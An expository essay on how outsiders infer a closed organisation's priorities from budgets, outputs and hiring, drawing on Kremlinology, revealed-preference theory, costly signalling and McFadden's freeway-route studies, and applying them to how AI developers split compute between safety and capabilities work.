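# Inferring a closed organisation's priorities from its budgets, outputs and staff

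## Closed organisations and the indicators outsiders use

Governments, agencies and companies often make decisions in private, so outsiders who need to know what those decisions aim at usually reason backwards from what they can see. An analyst who studies a defence ministry may know that it bought forty transport aircraft last year and no tanks, that it promoted two logistics officers over better-known field commanders, and that its latest published doctrine is mostly about defending the border. She does not know what the minister and the generals said when they made these decisions. From the purchases and promotions, she might conclude that the ministry now cares more about moving troops abroad than about the border, despite its published doctrine. Analysts have drawn similar inferences about communist parties, central banks and, more recently, the companies that build advanced AI.

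A priority is the weight an organisation gives one aim against another when it cannot fully serve both, so a ministry that could afford every aircraft and tank it wanted would reveal nothing about how it weighs them by buying them all. A closed organisation is one whose internal deliberations outsiders cannot observe. A company that publishes hundreds of pages a month is still closed if nobody outside hears the argument over what to build. An indicator is something observable that an analyst takes as evidence of a priority, such as an aircraft order or a promotion.

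### From allocation to priority

The analyst first establishes what the organisation allocated (how much money, how many people, which goods), then infers from this what it valued. The two steps are easy to treat as one, because a well-documented allocation makes the conclusion about values feel well documented too.

Outsiders can observe a purchase correctly and still misjudge its purpose, as American intelligence agencies did with Iraq's aluminium tubes. Before the 2003 war, Iraq tried to buy the tubes in breach of United Nations sanctions. *Technical Difficulties*, from Brookings, puts the number at 60,000. The agencies correctly detected the attempt, but most of them concluded that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. In October 2002 they treated the order as compelling evidence that Baghdad was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, the Iraq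 Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found no evidence that the tubes were meant for centrifuges and judged that they were most likely for 81-millimetre rockets. *Case Study*, a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the failure, attributes the misjudgment of the nuclear programme chiefly to the agencies' misreading of why Iraq wanted the tubes.

According to the commission, analysts had concentrated on whether the tubes could work in centrifuges, which they could. A better question was whether the order looked more like one from a rocket maker or a centrifuge builder. That evidence pointed to rockets, because the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq also said that the tubes were for rockets, but analysts dismissed the statement as a cover story, and by then almost nothing could have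 disproved the centrifuge theory.

The same agencies had made the opposite mistake about Iraq a decade earlier. In November 1990 they judged an Iraqi bomb unlikely before the late 1990s because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme, although Iraq had a broad one. This failure to establish how Iraq was allocating its resources contributed to the later failure to interpret an allocation. After missing a hidden programme once, some analysts came to read contrary evidence as a sign of good concealment.

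Economists call inferring values from choices "revealed preference". They call it an "identification problem" when several different sets of priorities would have produced the same behaviour. For example, an organisation might have ordered tubes because it wanted rockets or because it wanted a bomb.

### Kremlinology and what came after it

The best-known example is Kremlinology, the attempt to follow power struggles among Soviet leaders through indirect evidence. The word was already in use when the economist Peter Wiles wrote *Kremlinology* (1956). He credited the practice to ex-Communists and listed its tools: card indices, detailed chronologies, the order in which names appeared in print, and guesses about who was behind each promotion.

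Émigrés had an advantage here. Boris Nicolaevsky belonged to the Mensheviks, the Bolsheviks' old rivals in Russian social democracy, and knew the party's factions from their beginnings. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* thought his studies of the struggle after Stalin's death were probably closer to the truth than anyone else's because he knew this background. Franz Borkenau, another pioneer, maintained that the method was the only one relevant to Soviet conditions. A reviewer in *The Spectator* (1961) blamed such exaggerated claims for the mistrust of the method. American universities mostly avoided it. Myron Rush, an analyst of Soviet politics, complained in *Esoteric Communication in Soviet Politics* that academics preferred to study institutions for which they had plenty of data and left the leadership to journalists and government analysts.

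Kremlinologists could agree on the facts and still disagree about what a leader wanted. Georgy Malenkov, who had argued in public for faster growth in consumer goods, resigned as Soviet premier in February 1955. Wiles saw this as a victory of reactionaries over a reformer, and pointed to the belligerent speeches two marshals gave afterwards. The journalist Edward Crankshaw, whose book Wiles was reviewing, doubted that the leaders had fought over industrial policy, since Malenkov had never proposed to put heavy industry second. The historian Robert Conquest argued in *In Defence of Kremlinology* (1962, reprinted by China Heritage in 2018) that Nikita Khrushchev took up the hard line to beat Malenkov, and moved the other way once he had won. Khrushchev's later conduct favours Conquest's reading. If it is right, an analyst who took Khrushchev's public support for the hard line as a sign of his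 priorities would have been misled.

Conquest defended the practice by arguing that anyone who comments on Soviet politics is inferring from scraps, so the only choice is whether to do it carefully. He also cited an example from his own 1961 book, which reconstructed the background to Khrushchev's Secret Speech of 1956, the denunciation of Stalin before a party congress. Working only from published facts, Conquest suggested that the other leaders had resisted, and that a determined group could have threatened to take the matter to the Central Committee or the congress itself. Later in 1961, Khrushchev told another congress that he and his allies had made just that threat. The inference is impressive, but Conquest chose the example himself, and a few correct inferences don't give a success rate without a count of the wrong ones.

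Other closed governments also attracted outside watchers. People who followed Chinese politics from abroad, many of them at consulates in Hong Kong, were called China watchers, by analogy with birdwatchers, and those who study North Korea are called "Pyongyangologists". In 2016 an essayist in The American Interest wanted to revive the practice for Vladimir Putin's Russia by studying appointments, decrees and seating plans and ignoring the official explanations. The essayist concluded from the membership of Russia's Security Council that Putin would sooner or later lose office unless he changed the council or made it unimportant. Putin won further terms in 2018 and 2024, but the essay gives no way to tell whether the forecast was wrong or he had made the council unimportant.

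Investors do something similar with central banks. Until February 1994 the US Federal Reserve did not announce changes to its interest-rate target when it made them, so traders inferred the changes from its daily dealings in the money market.

A company's job postings can indicate its priorities. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the open positions at several AI companies. They found 15 openings at OpenAI for a consumer device, one of them for camera software on battery-powered portable hardware, and inferred roughly what the device would be. They also counted 21 openings connected with chip design at OpenAI and none at Anthropic. They did not conclude that Anthropic cared less about computing power, because it was also hiring people to oversee data centres that outside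 firms design and build for it.

### What each indicator costs to fake

An organisation that knows outsiders are watching may pretend to have priorities it lacks. How far an analyst can trust an indicator therefore depends partly on the resources needed to fake it. A costly signal is an act that would take more resources than an organisation without the stated priority would be willing to commit. The common indicators differ considerably in how close they come to meeting this definition.

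Official statements can be informative even though they are the easiest indicator to produce. The essayist in The American Interest advised ignoring them altogether, because a spokesman can announce a commitment to almost anything in an afternoon, but Iraq's statement about the rockets was true. Some statements also have an audience that the speaker cannot risk misleading. Rush, in *A Neglected Source of Evidence*, argued that rival Soviet leaders, who could not campaign openly, used hidden messages in published texts to win support from officials below them. A false message would have confused the leader's own side, so these texts carried real information however dull they looked. Rush still treated them as one kind of evidence to weigh with everything else, not as a separate method.

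Outputs (weapons, products, research papers) take work to make, and a rocket that flies is hard to fake. However, an organisation can easily choose which outputs to show. If a laboratory finishes ten studies and releases only the four most flattering, outsiders get a misleading picture even though all four are genuine. This selection is the publication filter, and it affects anything an organisation releases voluntarily.

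How much a personnel decision reveals about priorities depends a lot on whether it transfers power. A minister who appoints a reformer for show still gives that person real authority to sign off on decisions. A grand title without staff or money commits the organisation to much less, and a job advertisement to less still. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one posting may lead to ten hires, or one, or none, and that openings reveal little about who already works at a company. A firm that wanted to look serious about a subject could post dozens of vacancies with little consequence beyond annoying some applicants.

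A similar distinction applies between budget figures and actual spending. An accountant can move an existing programme under a more attractive heading in a few minutes, but money the organisation spends is no longer available for what it really wants. An analyst who sees a budget line double should therefore look for a matching increase in buildings, staff or orders to suppliers.

A long record of decisions is probably the hardest indicator to fake. Suppose a permit agency wants to appear to care about rivers. To keep up the appearance over several hundred applications, it must refuse permits it would have liked to grant and put up with the complaints and lawsuits. An agency that does this for years has more or less acquired the priority. A single decision is easier to fake, particularly when little depended on it.

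### AI developers as a mixed case

The companies that train the most capable AI models divide their effort between capabilities work, meant to make the systems able to do more, and safety work, meant to make them less likely to cause harm. People disagree about where the boundary lies. Outsiders do not hear a company's deliberations about how much priority to give each, but they have a great deal to read, including research papers, test results for new models, safety policies and hiring pages.

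*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose each of 100 items. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though the comparison is rough because 55 of the items were new and the team had made some of the others stricter. Two of the items bear directly on priorities: how a developer divides its compute (computing power) among the teams that build and release a model, and how it organises the employees who do that work. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed an organisation chart. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 0% on the nine compute items, but 60% on risks and 80% on mitigations, the measures a developer takes against those risks. A reader could therefore learn a fair amount about the dangers these two companies tested for, but not what share of their compute they used for the testing.

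Fuller disclosure would not necessarily show how much a company spends on safety. IBM, which scored 95 out of 100, put the cost of one of its models at $10 million: $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for preliminary searches over training settings, the final pre-training run, and the further training and experiments after it. The breakdown has no separate item for safety work. Some is presumably included in the last item, but nobody outside IBM could tell how much.

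The publication filter also applies here. Twelve of the 13 developers published evaluations of what their models could do, and four published evaluations of the risks when they released the model. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because capability results help to sell a model, while risk results may invite lawsuits. If so, a company could test capabilities and risks equally and still publish mostly capability results, so the imbalance in publications would be poor evidence of an imbalance in testing.

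Outside graders depend on disclosure much as other readers do. The summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74% the year before. The index team compiled Anthropic's initial report itself. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies from B+ to D- on information sharing. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), grades across the whole index rest largely on public material, together with a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer. A low grade for safety practice may therefore reflect either bad practice or limited disclosure.

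Even the figure for the total compute a developer controls is often an outsider's estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes its figures for individual developers as more tentative than the group's standard data. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, may be a more reliable source of financial figures, because investors can sue over falsehoods in it. But US accounting rules require a company to report only its total research and development costs, not how it divides them between safety and capabilities.

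## What an allocation can and cannot say about priorities

Even if a company published how it divides its research budget between safety and capabilities, readers would still have to work out what the split implied about its priorities. Economists have studied this step since 1938, when Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a shopper's choices whether a price change had left the shopper better off.

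### Consistency across several choices

If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she presumably likes the chosen basket at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, she presumably likes the chosen one more, because otherwise she could have bought the other and spent the change on something extra.

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) put this in symbols in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. Let x_t be the basket the shopper buys in period t, and p_t the prices she faces. They call x_t "revealed preferred" to a basket y if p_t·x_t ≥ p_t·y, and "strictly revealed preferred" if p_t·x_t > p_t·y. A record of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if it contains no cycle with a strict step, meaning a chain x_1, x_2, ..., x_K in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and x_K is strictly revealed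 preferred to x_1.

An organisation can fail this test too. For example, an environmental agency might spend 100 units of money a year on river and air inspections. In the first year a river inspection costs 1 and an air inspection costs 2, and the agency buys 20 river inspections and 40 air inspections. The next year the prices swap, and it buys 40 river inspections and 20 air inspections. In each year it could have bought the other year's combination for 80 and spent the remaining 20 on more inspections. If the agency prefers more inspections to fewer, no fixed set of priorities can explain both choices. Either its priorities changed between the two years, or its choices didn't follow any.

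The economist Sydney Afriat later proposed measuring the size of a failure by how much waste an observer has to allow for before the contradiction goes away. For this agency, the observer has to allow for 20% of the budget, which is a lot. A 1% failure might just come from rounding orders.

Afriat's better-known result concerns records that pass. *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964, published in a journal in 1967) shows how to build a utility function, a rule that scores every possible basket, from a finite list of purchases. By Afriat's theorem, a record satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units never become more valuable as their number grows.) To build one, the observer looks for a score u_t for each purchase and a positive number λ_t for the value of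 extra money at the time, such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of purchases s and t. A computer can quickly check whether such numbers exist.

So a consistent record shows that the organisation behaves as if it were maximising something. McFadden (1975), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, kept to this "as if" reading when he inferred how a state highway division chose freeway routes. The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique utility function, and usually many fit. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Encyclopedia.pub) notes that a finite set of choices can leave the ordering of preferences undetermined.

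The test is useless with only one allocation, because a contradiction needs two choices. A single allocation passes whether the organisation gave an aim everything or nothing. An outsider can conclude only that the organisation liked this split at least as much as any other it could have afforded, and even that assumes it was free to choose and knew what it was doing.

A second observation doesn't always help. If prices stay the same, the budget rises from 100 to 400, and the organisation spends the whole budget both times, it could not have afforded its later purchases in the earlier year, so the two choices can't contradict each other. The test can find a contradiction only when prices shift so that each year's budget would have covered some combinations of purchases that the other year's would not.

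### One allocation, many possible weights

Suppose that an organisation splits 100 units between two aims, S and C, that a unit costs the same for either, and that S gets 6. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed about that share of its research and development compute to safety for one week in July 2026. We can infer that the organisation gives S a weight of 6% only under a particular assumption about how it trades the two aims against each other.

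Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ. If a is the weight on S, the organisation's total value is

V = [a·S^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

and when σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes S^a × C^(1−a). An organisation that wants the most value from its 100 units will keep moving them between the aims until the last unit adds as much in S as in C. At that point a·S^(−1/σ) = (1−a)·C^(−1/σ), which rearranges to

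a/(1−a) = (S/C)^(1/σ).

Here S/C is 6/94, or about 0.064. With σ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the right-hand side is about 0.004 and a is about 0.4%. With σ = 1 the right-hand side stays at 0.064 and a is 6%. With σ = 2 the right-hand side is the square root of 0.064, about 0.25, and a is about 20%.

σ measures how readily the organisation substitutes one aim for the other. If S becomes 1% cheaper relative to C, the ratio of S to C rises by about σ per cent. When σ is low, the organisation wants both aims served, so it would accept a split as lopsided as 6 to 94 only if it cared very little about S. An organisation with a high σ treats the aims as nearly interchangeable, and even a moderate preference for C leads it to put most of its money there. With σ = 10, the same 6 units would imply a weight of about 43% on S.

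An outsider could estimate σ by observing how spending on S changes when its price changes. The table gives the spending on S that the formula predicts if the price of S halves and the total budget stays at 100.

| σ | Implied weight on S | Spending on S at the old price | Spending on S at half the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 6 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 6% | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 20% | 6 | 11.3 |

σ is difficult to estimate for computing power because an hour on a chip costs the same whether it runs a safety experiment or a capabilities experiment, so the relative price never changes. However, the amount an hour achieves can change. If researchers found a way to get twice as much safety out of each experiment, the effect would be equivalent to halving the price of safety. A developer with σ = 0.5 would then cut its safety spending by more than a quarter, and one with σ = 2 would nearly double it,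 although neither had changed its priorities. Outsiders can rarely measure how productive the experiments are, so they usually have to guess σ.

By the same formula, an organisation that has divided its money sensibly values the next unit spent on S exactly as much as the next unit spent on C, even if S gets only 6 of the 100. A small share therefore doesn't show that the organisation thinks more work on S would be a waste, though people often read it that way.

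### When the budget grows

Suppose that the budget grows from 100 to 400 in a year, and spending on an activity S rises from 10 to 20. Spending on S has doubled, but its share of the budget has halved, from 10% to 5%. A spokesman could truthfully cite the increase in spending, and a critic could truthfully cite the fall in share.

The marginal allocation is where the next unit goes. The organisation put 10 of its 300 extra units into S, or about 3.3%. This is lower than the new average of 5% because the average still includes the previous year's decisions. The marginal allocation is generally the better guide to what the organisation is prioritising now. The amount S receives matters more than either percentage when judging whether S has enough resources to succeed.

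A low marginal allocation still has several explanations. In the formula above, growth alone leaves the share unchanged, so S should have received 40. S may have received only 20 because the organisation came to care more about C, or the formula may be wrong for this organisation. A factory that quadruples its output may need only twice as many fire wardens, and a family whose income quadruples will usually spend a smaller share of it on food without caring less about food. One-off purchases can also lower the marginal share. If 200 of the extra 300 units paid for a building, S received 10 of the remaining 100, which is the same 10% as before.

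Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If a developer's total compute grew fourfold every year and its safety compute doubled every year, it would have eight times as much safety compute after three years, but a safety share that started at 10% would have fallen to 1.25%.

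### Constraints and beliefs

The analysis so far assumes the organisation can choose any split it can pay for. In practice it may spend only 6 on S because too few people can do the work. Then 6 is a lower bound on what it would like to spend, and with σ = 1 its weight on S is at least 6%. If a law requires the organisation to spend at least 6 and it spends exactly that, its weight on S is at most 6%. An analyst who doesn't know about the shortage or the law can't tell whether to adjust the 6% estimate up or down.

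People can disagree about whether something counts as a constraint. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) warns that the company would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated to slow down. If so, its current allocation partly reflects pressure from rivals. A critic could answer that Anthropic is free to spend less on capabilities and fall behind, and that its choice not to shows how much it values keeping up. Both explanations fit the current spending, and nobody can test their different predictions about what would happen if the pressure eased until it does.

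It is also easy to mistake an organisation's beliefs for its values. Suppose three river authorities each spend 6% of their budgets on flood defence. The northern authority cares a lot about preventing floods but thinks repairing a few gates will prevent nearly all of them. The eastern authority cares just as much but thinks nothing beyond the gates would work. The western authority doesn't care much about floods. An outsider couldn't tell from the 6% share alone which authorities care most about preventing floods.

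The northern authority would have a reason to spend more if the repaired gates failed, and the eastern authority would have one if someone invented a cheap barrier. The western authority would have no reason of its own to change in either case, though it might still spend more after a flood to calm angry voters. Analysts who want to distinguish beliefs from values should therefore look at how spending responds to events, preferably ones that attract little public attention.

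An organisation can also free resources for one aim by cutting something the analyst isn't watching. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator in the model tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe, within limits on how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed. In one set of simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development goes ahead at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested, which also cuts capability research, reduces it by less than one further percentage point.

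These percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can verify yet. The model is still a useful counterexample because its regulator, whose only goal is safety (within the limits), can do nearly as well as possible without changing capability research. An outsider who judged the regulator's priorities by whether capability research had shrunk would conclude that it didn't care about safety. If they saw the safety share decline after its early peak, they might conclude that the regulator had stopped caring, even though the early peak was part of the plan.

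### Choosers who make mistakes

Revealed preference also assumes that the chooser is competent. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without this assumption. They were writing about AI systems that try to learn what humans want by watching them, but the question also applies to organisations.

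In this set-up, a reward function R describes what the agent wants, and a policy π describes what it does in every situation. A planner p turns R into π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all the agent's skill and errors. In a ministry, it would include the budget rules, the committees and the minister's tendency to procrastinate. The observer knows π perfectly and wants to recover R.

An observer can't infer an organisation's priorities from its behaviour π alone. For any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π. An organisation that spends a given amount on a goal might want that goal and be bad at achieving it, or want it very little and be good at getting what it wants. More observations don't help, since π already specifies what the organisation would do in every situation.

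Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation does not work either. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be, for example that the agent wants nothing and acts by rote, or that it wants only to do exactly what it does. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length. If a ministry appears to want a secure border and to choose good means to it, a program only slightly longer describes a ministry that wants an insecure border and reliably chooses the worst means to it.

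This argument may prove too much, because a similar one applies to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and one could construct a short, absurd explanation in which the starting conditions are empty and the "law" is just a list of everything that happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to physics. The weakest part of the case is the claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture. They argue that a full account of human biases would be very complicated, but human behaviour is very complicated too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might well use the person's actual wants and biases.

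Defenders of the result can answer that physicists mostly need predictions, whereas someone who wants to know an agent's values must correctly separate the agent's wants from its errors. The mirror-image explanation is also harder to dismiss than the other absurd ones. It is slightly longer because it flips two signs, but it would be odd to decide what a ministry wants because of a few extra characters of code.

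Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that people can never know each other's preferences. People routinely judge one another's aims and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. The same seems true of analysts who study organisations. They can reasonably assume that a ministry doesn't systematically choose the worst means to its ends, even though no amount of budget data could prove it. An analyst who only wants to forecast next year's budget may not need this assumption.

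Ordinary incompetence is a bigger practical problem than mirror images. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that the agent wanted to fail. A company that says it cares about S but neglects it may be insincere or badly run. One way to tell is to see whether it fixes an easily fixed mistake after somebody points it out. A badly run company that cares about S probably will, eventually.

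### Decisions that several people make

This section has so far treated an organisation as a single decision-maker, but there may not be one. *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison's study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, sets out three models of how governments act. In the rational actor model, a government chooses the best means to its ends, as a person would. In the organisational process model, its actions are the outputs of large agencies following their routines. In the governmental politics model, its actions result from bargaining among officials who want different things, and the outcome may be something that none of them would have chosen.

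Allison's models lead to different readings of the same evidence. American reconnaissance aircraft photographed uncamouflaged Soviet missile sites in Cuba. An analyst using the rational actor model has to ask what Moscow gained by letting the Americans see them. Allison thought a better explanation was that the crews built the sites as they did in the Soviet Union, where they had no need to hide them. Budgets are often the product of routine too. If officials draw up each year's budget by adding a few per cent to last year's, the shares may reflect the priorities of people who retired long ago.

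Allison's critics thought he had assigned too little responsibility to the president. Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that a president selects his own advisers and decides whose advice to take, so the bargaining among them still largely reflects his values. This seems right for large decisions that a leader follows closely, as Kennedy did during the Cuban missile crisis, but less convincing for the thousands of smaller decisions that make up most of a budget.

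Bargaining can also produce choices that fail the consistency test even if everyone involved is consistent. Suppose that a board decides by majority vote how much to spend on S, and that its members form three factions of equal size:

- The thrifty faction wants to spend as little as possible. It ranks 5 units first, then 10, then 20.
- The moderate faction likes 10 best, and would rather spend too much than too little. It ranks 10 first, then 20, then 5.
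- The all-or-nothing faction wants a full programme, and thinks that half a programme wastes money. It ranks 20 first, then 5, then 10.

When the board votes on two options at a time, the thrifty and all-or-nothing factions choose 5 over 10, the thrifty and moderate factions choose 10 over 20, and the moderate and all-or-nothing factions choose 20 over 5. An outsider watching these decisions over successive years would see the board prefer 5 to 10, 10 to 20, and 20 to 5. She might conclude that its priorities had changed or that it was irrational, although no member had changed their mind. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in the eighteenth century.

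If the board votes on two amounts first and then on the winner against the remaining one, a chair who sets the order of votes can get any result. To get 20, the chair first puts 5 against 10, which 5 wins, and then puts 5 against 20. To get 5, the chair starts with 10 against 20. The final allocation may therefore reflect the chair's priorities more than the board's.

The cycle disappears if the all-or-nothing faction comes to think that half a programme is better than a minimal one, so that it ranks 20 first, then 10, then 5. Now 10 beats both alternatives, whatever the order of votes. The board behaves like a single chooser with the priorities of its moderate faction, and an analyst can treat it as one. But she should be careful about what she infers from a change in spending. If thrifty members replace a few moderates, spending could drop from 10 to 5 even though most of the board thinks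 as it did before.

### Organisations that know outsiders are watching

An organisation may change its budget because analysts are reading it. An easier response is to make claims about its priorities. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, commits the sender to nothing and can't be checked. Cheap talk can still carry information when the two sides want similar things. A driver who signals left is usually about to turn left, because neither she nor the driver behind her wants a collision. Cheap talk carries much less information when the speaker wants the audience to believe the same thing whatever the truth is, as a company normally does when it describes its own commitment to safety.

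Costly signals can avoid this problem, but their absolute cost matters less than the difference in cost between sincere and insincere organisations. Suppose that public trust is worth 10 to any company, and that opening its laboratories to inspectors costs a careful company 4 and a careless one 12. Only the careful company will do it, so outsiders can infer from the inspections that the company is careful. If inspections cost every company 4, careless companies would allow them too, and outsiders would learn nothing. If they cost every company 12, no company would allow them.

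The theory comes largely from the study of international crises, in which each government wants the other to think it is willing to fight. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, traces the influential distinction between "sinking costs" and "tying hands" to the political scientist James Fearon, who drew it in 1997. A government sinks costs when it spends resources up front, for instance by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it does something that will hurt it only if it later backs down, such as making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

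*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) adds installment costs and reducible costs to the two earlier mechanisms, tying hands and sinking costs. Installment costs fall due over time, whatever happens. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender may later recover some of them. A policy brief from CSET, a technology and security centre at Georgetown University, applies all four to AI. A developer ties its hands by publicly promising to test its models, and sinks costs by building testing facilities. It takes on installment costs if it agrees to keep accounting for how it uses the chips in its data centres. Investing in models whose workings people can interpret is a reducible cost, because later benefits may offset the investment.

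Experiments suggest that audiences don't respond to costly signals quite as the theory predicts. In three experiments reported in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), Quek randomly gave some participants more reason to stand firm. These participants were more likely to sink costs, so the signal carried information, but the people who received it didn't give way as the senders expected. In the later experiments on all four mechanisms, each made the sender more credible when costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

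Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested members of the Israeli parliament, who have more practice at judging signals of resolve than most experimental subjects. Both sinking costs and tying hands affected how resolved the legislators thought the other side was. But the legislators differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and these differences correlated with their views on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. Two analysts who already disagree about a company may therefore still disagree after it sends a costly signal.

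Being measured gives organisations a reason to adapt. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. This is known as Goodhart's law, which people now usually take to mean that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Suppose critics begin to rank organisations by the share they give to S. The organisation that spends 6 units on S and 94 on C could raise its reported share to 10% by relabelling 4 units of existing C work as S. If σ is 1, its implied weight on S would also rise to 10%. Alternatively, it could actually spend the 4 units on S, but on expensive projects that achieve little.

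Proposals to limit the compute that AI companies spend on capabilities have to account for companies adjusting or reframing their activities to escape the limit. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) require a definition that keeps working when companies do this. The simplest such definition counts everything a company does as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield reject it because companies could then no longer use their remaining compute for safety work, but they would still rather count some harmless work as capabilities than fail to count some capabilities work.

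Audits would also make it harder for a company to invent a figure. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. Eli Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. An auditor who counts chip-hours would still have to judge whether the work under the safety heading belongs there, and whether it was worth doing.

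Analysts can also look for allocations that an organisation made before anyone used them to rank it. In the example, an old ledger that puts 6 units under S is better evidence of priorities than a new report that puts 10 there, because nobody had a reason to move the other 4 there in the ledger's year.

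## Statistical studies of an agency's past decisions

A long record of decisions can narrow down priorities that a single budget leaves open. Suppose a highway agency pays an extra $10 million for a route that spares 300 homes. If it cares only about money and homes, it must value each home at about $33,000 or more, but the figure could be $40,000 or $4 million. Suppose it also turned down a route that would have spared 200 homes for an extra $10 million, or $50,000 each. Together, the two decisions imply that it values a home at between about $33,000 and $50,000. An annual budget rarely allows this inference because it doesn't list rejected options or their costs.

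Real agencies are less predictable. Sooner or later this agency will refuse to pay $25,000 for each home spared, perhaps because the route crosses a marsh, and then no single value per home will fit all its decisions. Statisticians handle this by assuming that an agency's choices look partly random to anyone who can't see everything the agency considered.

### Freeway routes in California

McFadden's 1975 paper on freeway routes set out the theory for doing this, and McFadden's 1976 sequel applied it to routes that the California Division of Highways had chosen. The statistical model, known as a logit, gives each possible route i a score. In a simple version with only two considerations, the score is V_i = −a·cost_i − b·homes_i, where cost is in millions of dollars and homes is the number the route would destroy. The probability that the agency chooses route i is

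P_i = e^(V_i) / Σ_j e^(V_j),

where the sum runs over all the routes it considered, including i.

For example, suppose route A costs $30 million and destroys 400 homes, while route B costs $40 million and destroys 100. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.004, A scores −4.6 and B scores −4.4, so the agency has about a 55% chance of choosing B. In practice the researcher knows the choices and has to estimate a and b, using a computer to try different values and keep the ones that make the agency's actual choices most probable.

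The ratio of the two coefficients gives the implicit trade-off. Losing one more home lowers a route's score by 0.004, as much as an extra cost of 0.004/0.1 = 0.04 million dollars, so the agency acts as if a home were worth $40,000. The coefficients mean little separately because their size also depends on how erratic the choices look. If both were half as large, the agency would choose B only about 52% of the time, but the implied value of a home would still be $40,000.

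One weakness of the formula is that adding a third route never changes the odds between the first two. Suppose the agency is equally likely to choose A or B, and its engineers then draw up a third route that differs from A by one block. The formula now gives each route a one-third chance, although B's chance is presumably still about one half. A researcher who ignores this may misjudge the trade-off if many routes are near-duplicates.

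McFadden tested the form of the Division's cost-benefit calculation, the values it implicitly placed on indirect benefits and costs, and the influence of political factors on its routes. The form matters because an agency could subtract costs from benefits or divide benefits by costs, and the two can favour different routes. A $10 million route with benefits of $20 million has the better ratio, but a $40 million route with benefits of $60 million has the larger surplus. To test for an indirect cost, a researcher adds it to each route's score as a separate term. A coefficient near zero would mean that the agency chose as if the cost didn't matter. The same method works for political factors. If a city council's opposition still helps to predict the route after the model has accounted for costs and benefits, the agency was responding to the opposition, or to something that usually accompanies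 it.

McFadden was right to claim only that the agency behaved "as if" it followed the estimated rule. In *The Highway Administrator Looks at Values* (1969), an inside account of the Division's procedures, the officials Legarra and Lammers wrote that it had never tried to assign real values to a freeway's effects on a community. An estimate that the Division valued a home at $40,000 could therefore predict its next route well even if nobody there had ever used that number or thought that homes had a price.

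The Division's engineers studied the alternatives and the State Highway Engineer recommended one, but a commission of seven unpaid members appointed by the governor made the final decision. According to Legarra and Lammers, traffic and construction costs had dominated these decisions for many years, but community effects had recently become more important than either. The two officials had a reason to say this, because they were answering critics who thought highway engineers insensitive. If they were right, a single estimate for the whole period would not accurately describe either the earlier or the later decisions. A researcher could check by estimating the coefficients separately for earlier and later routes.

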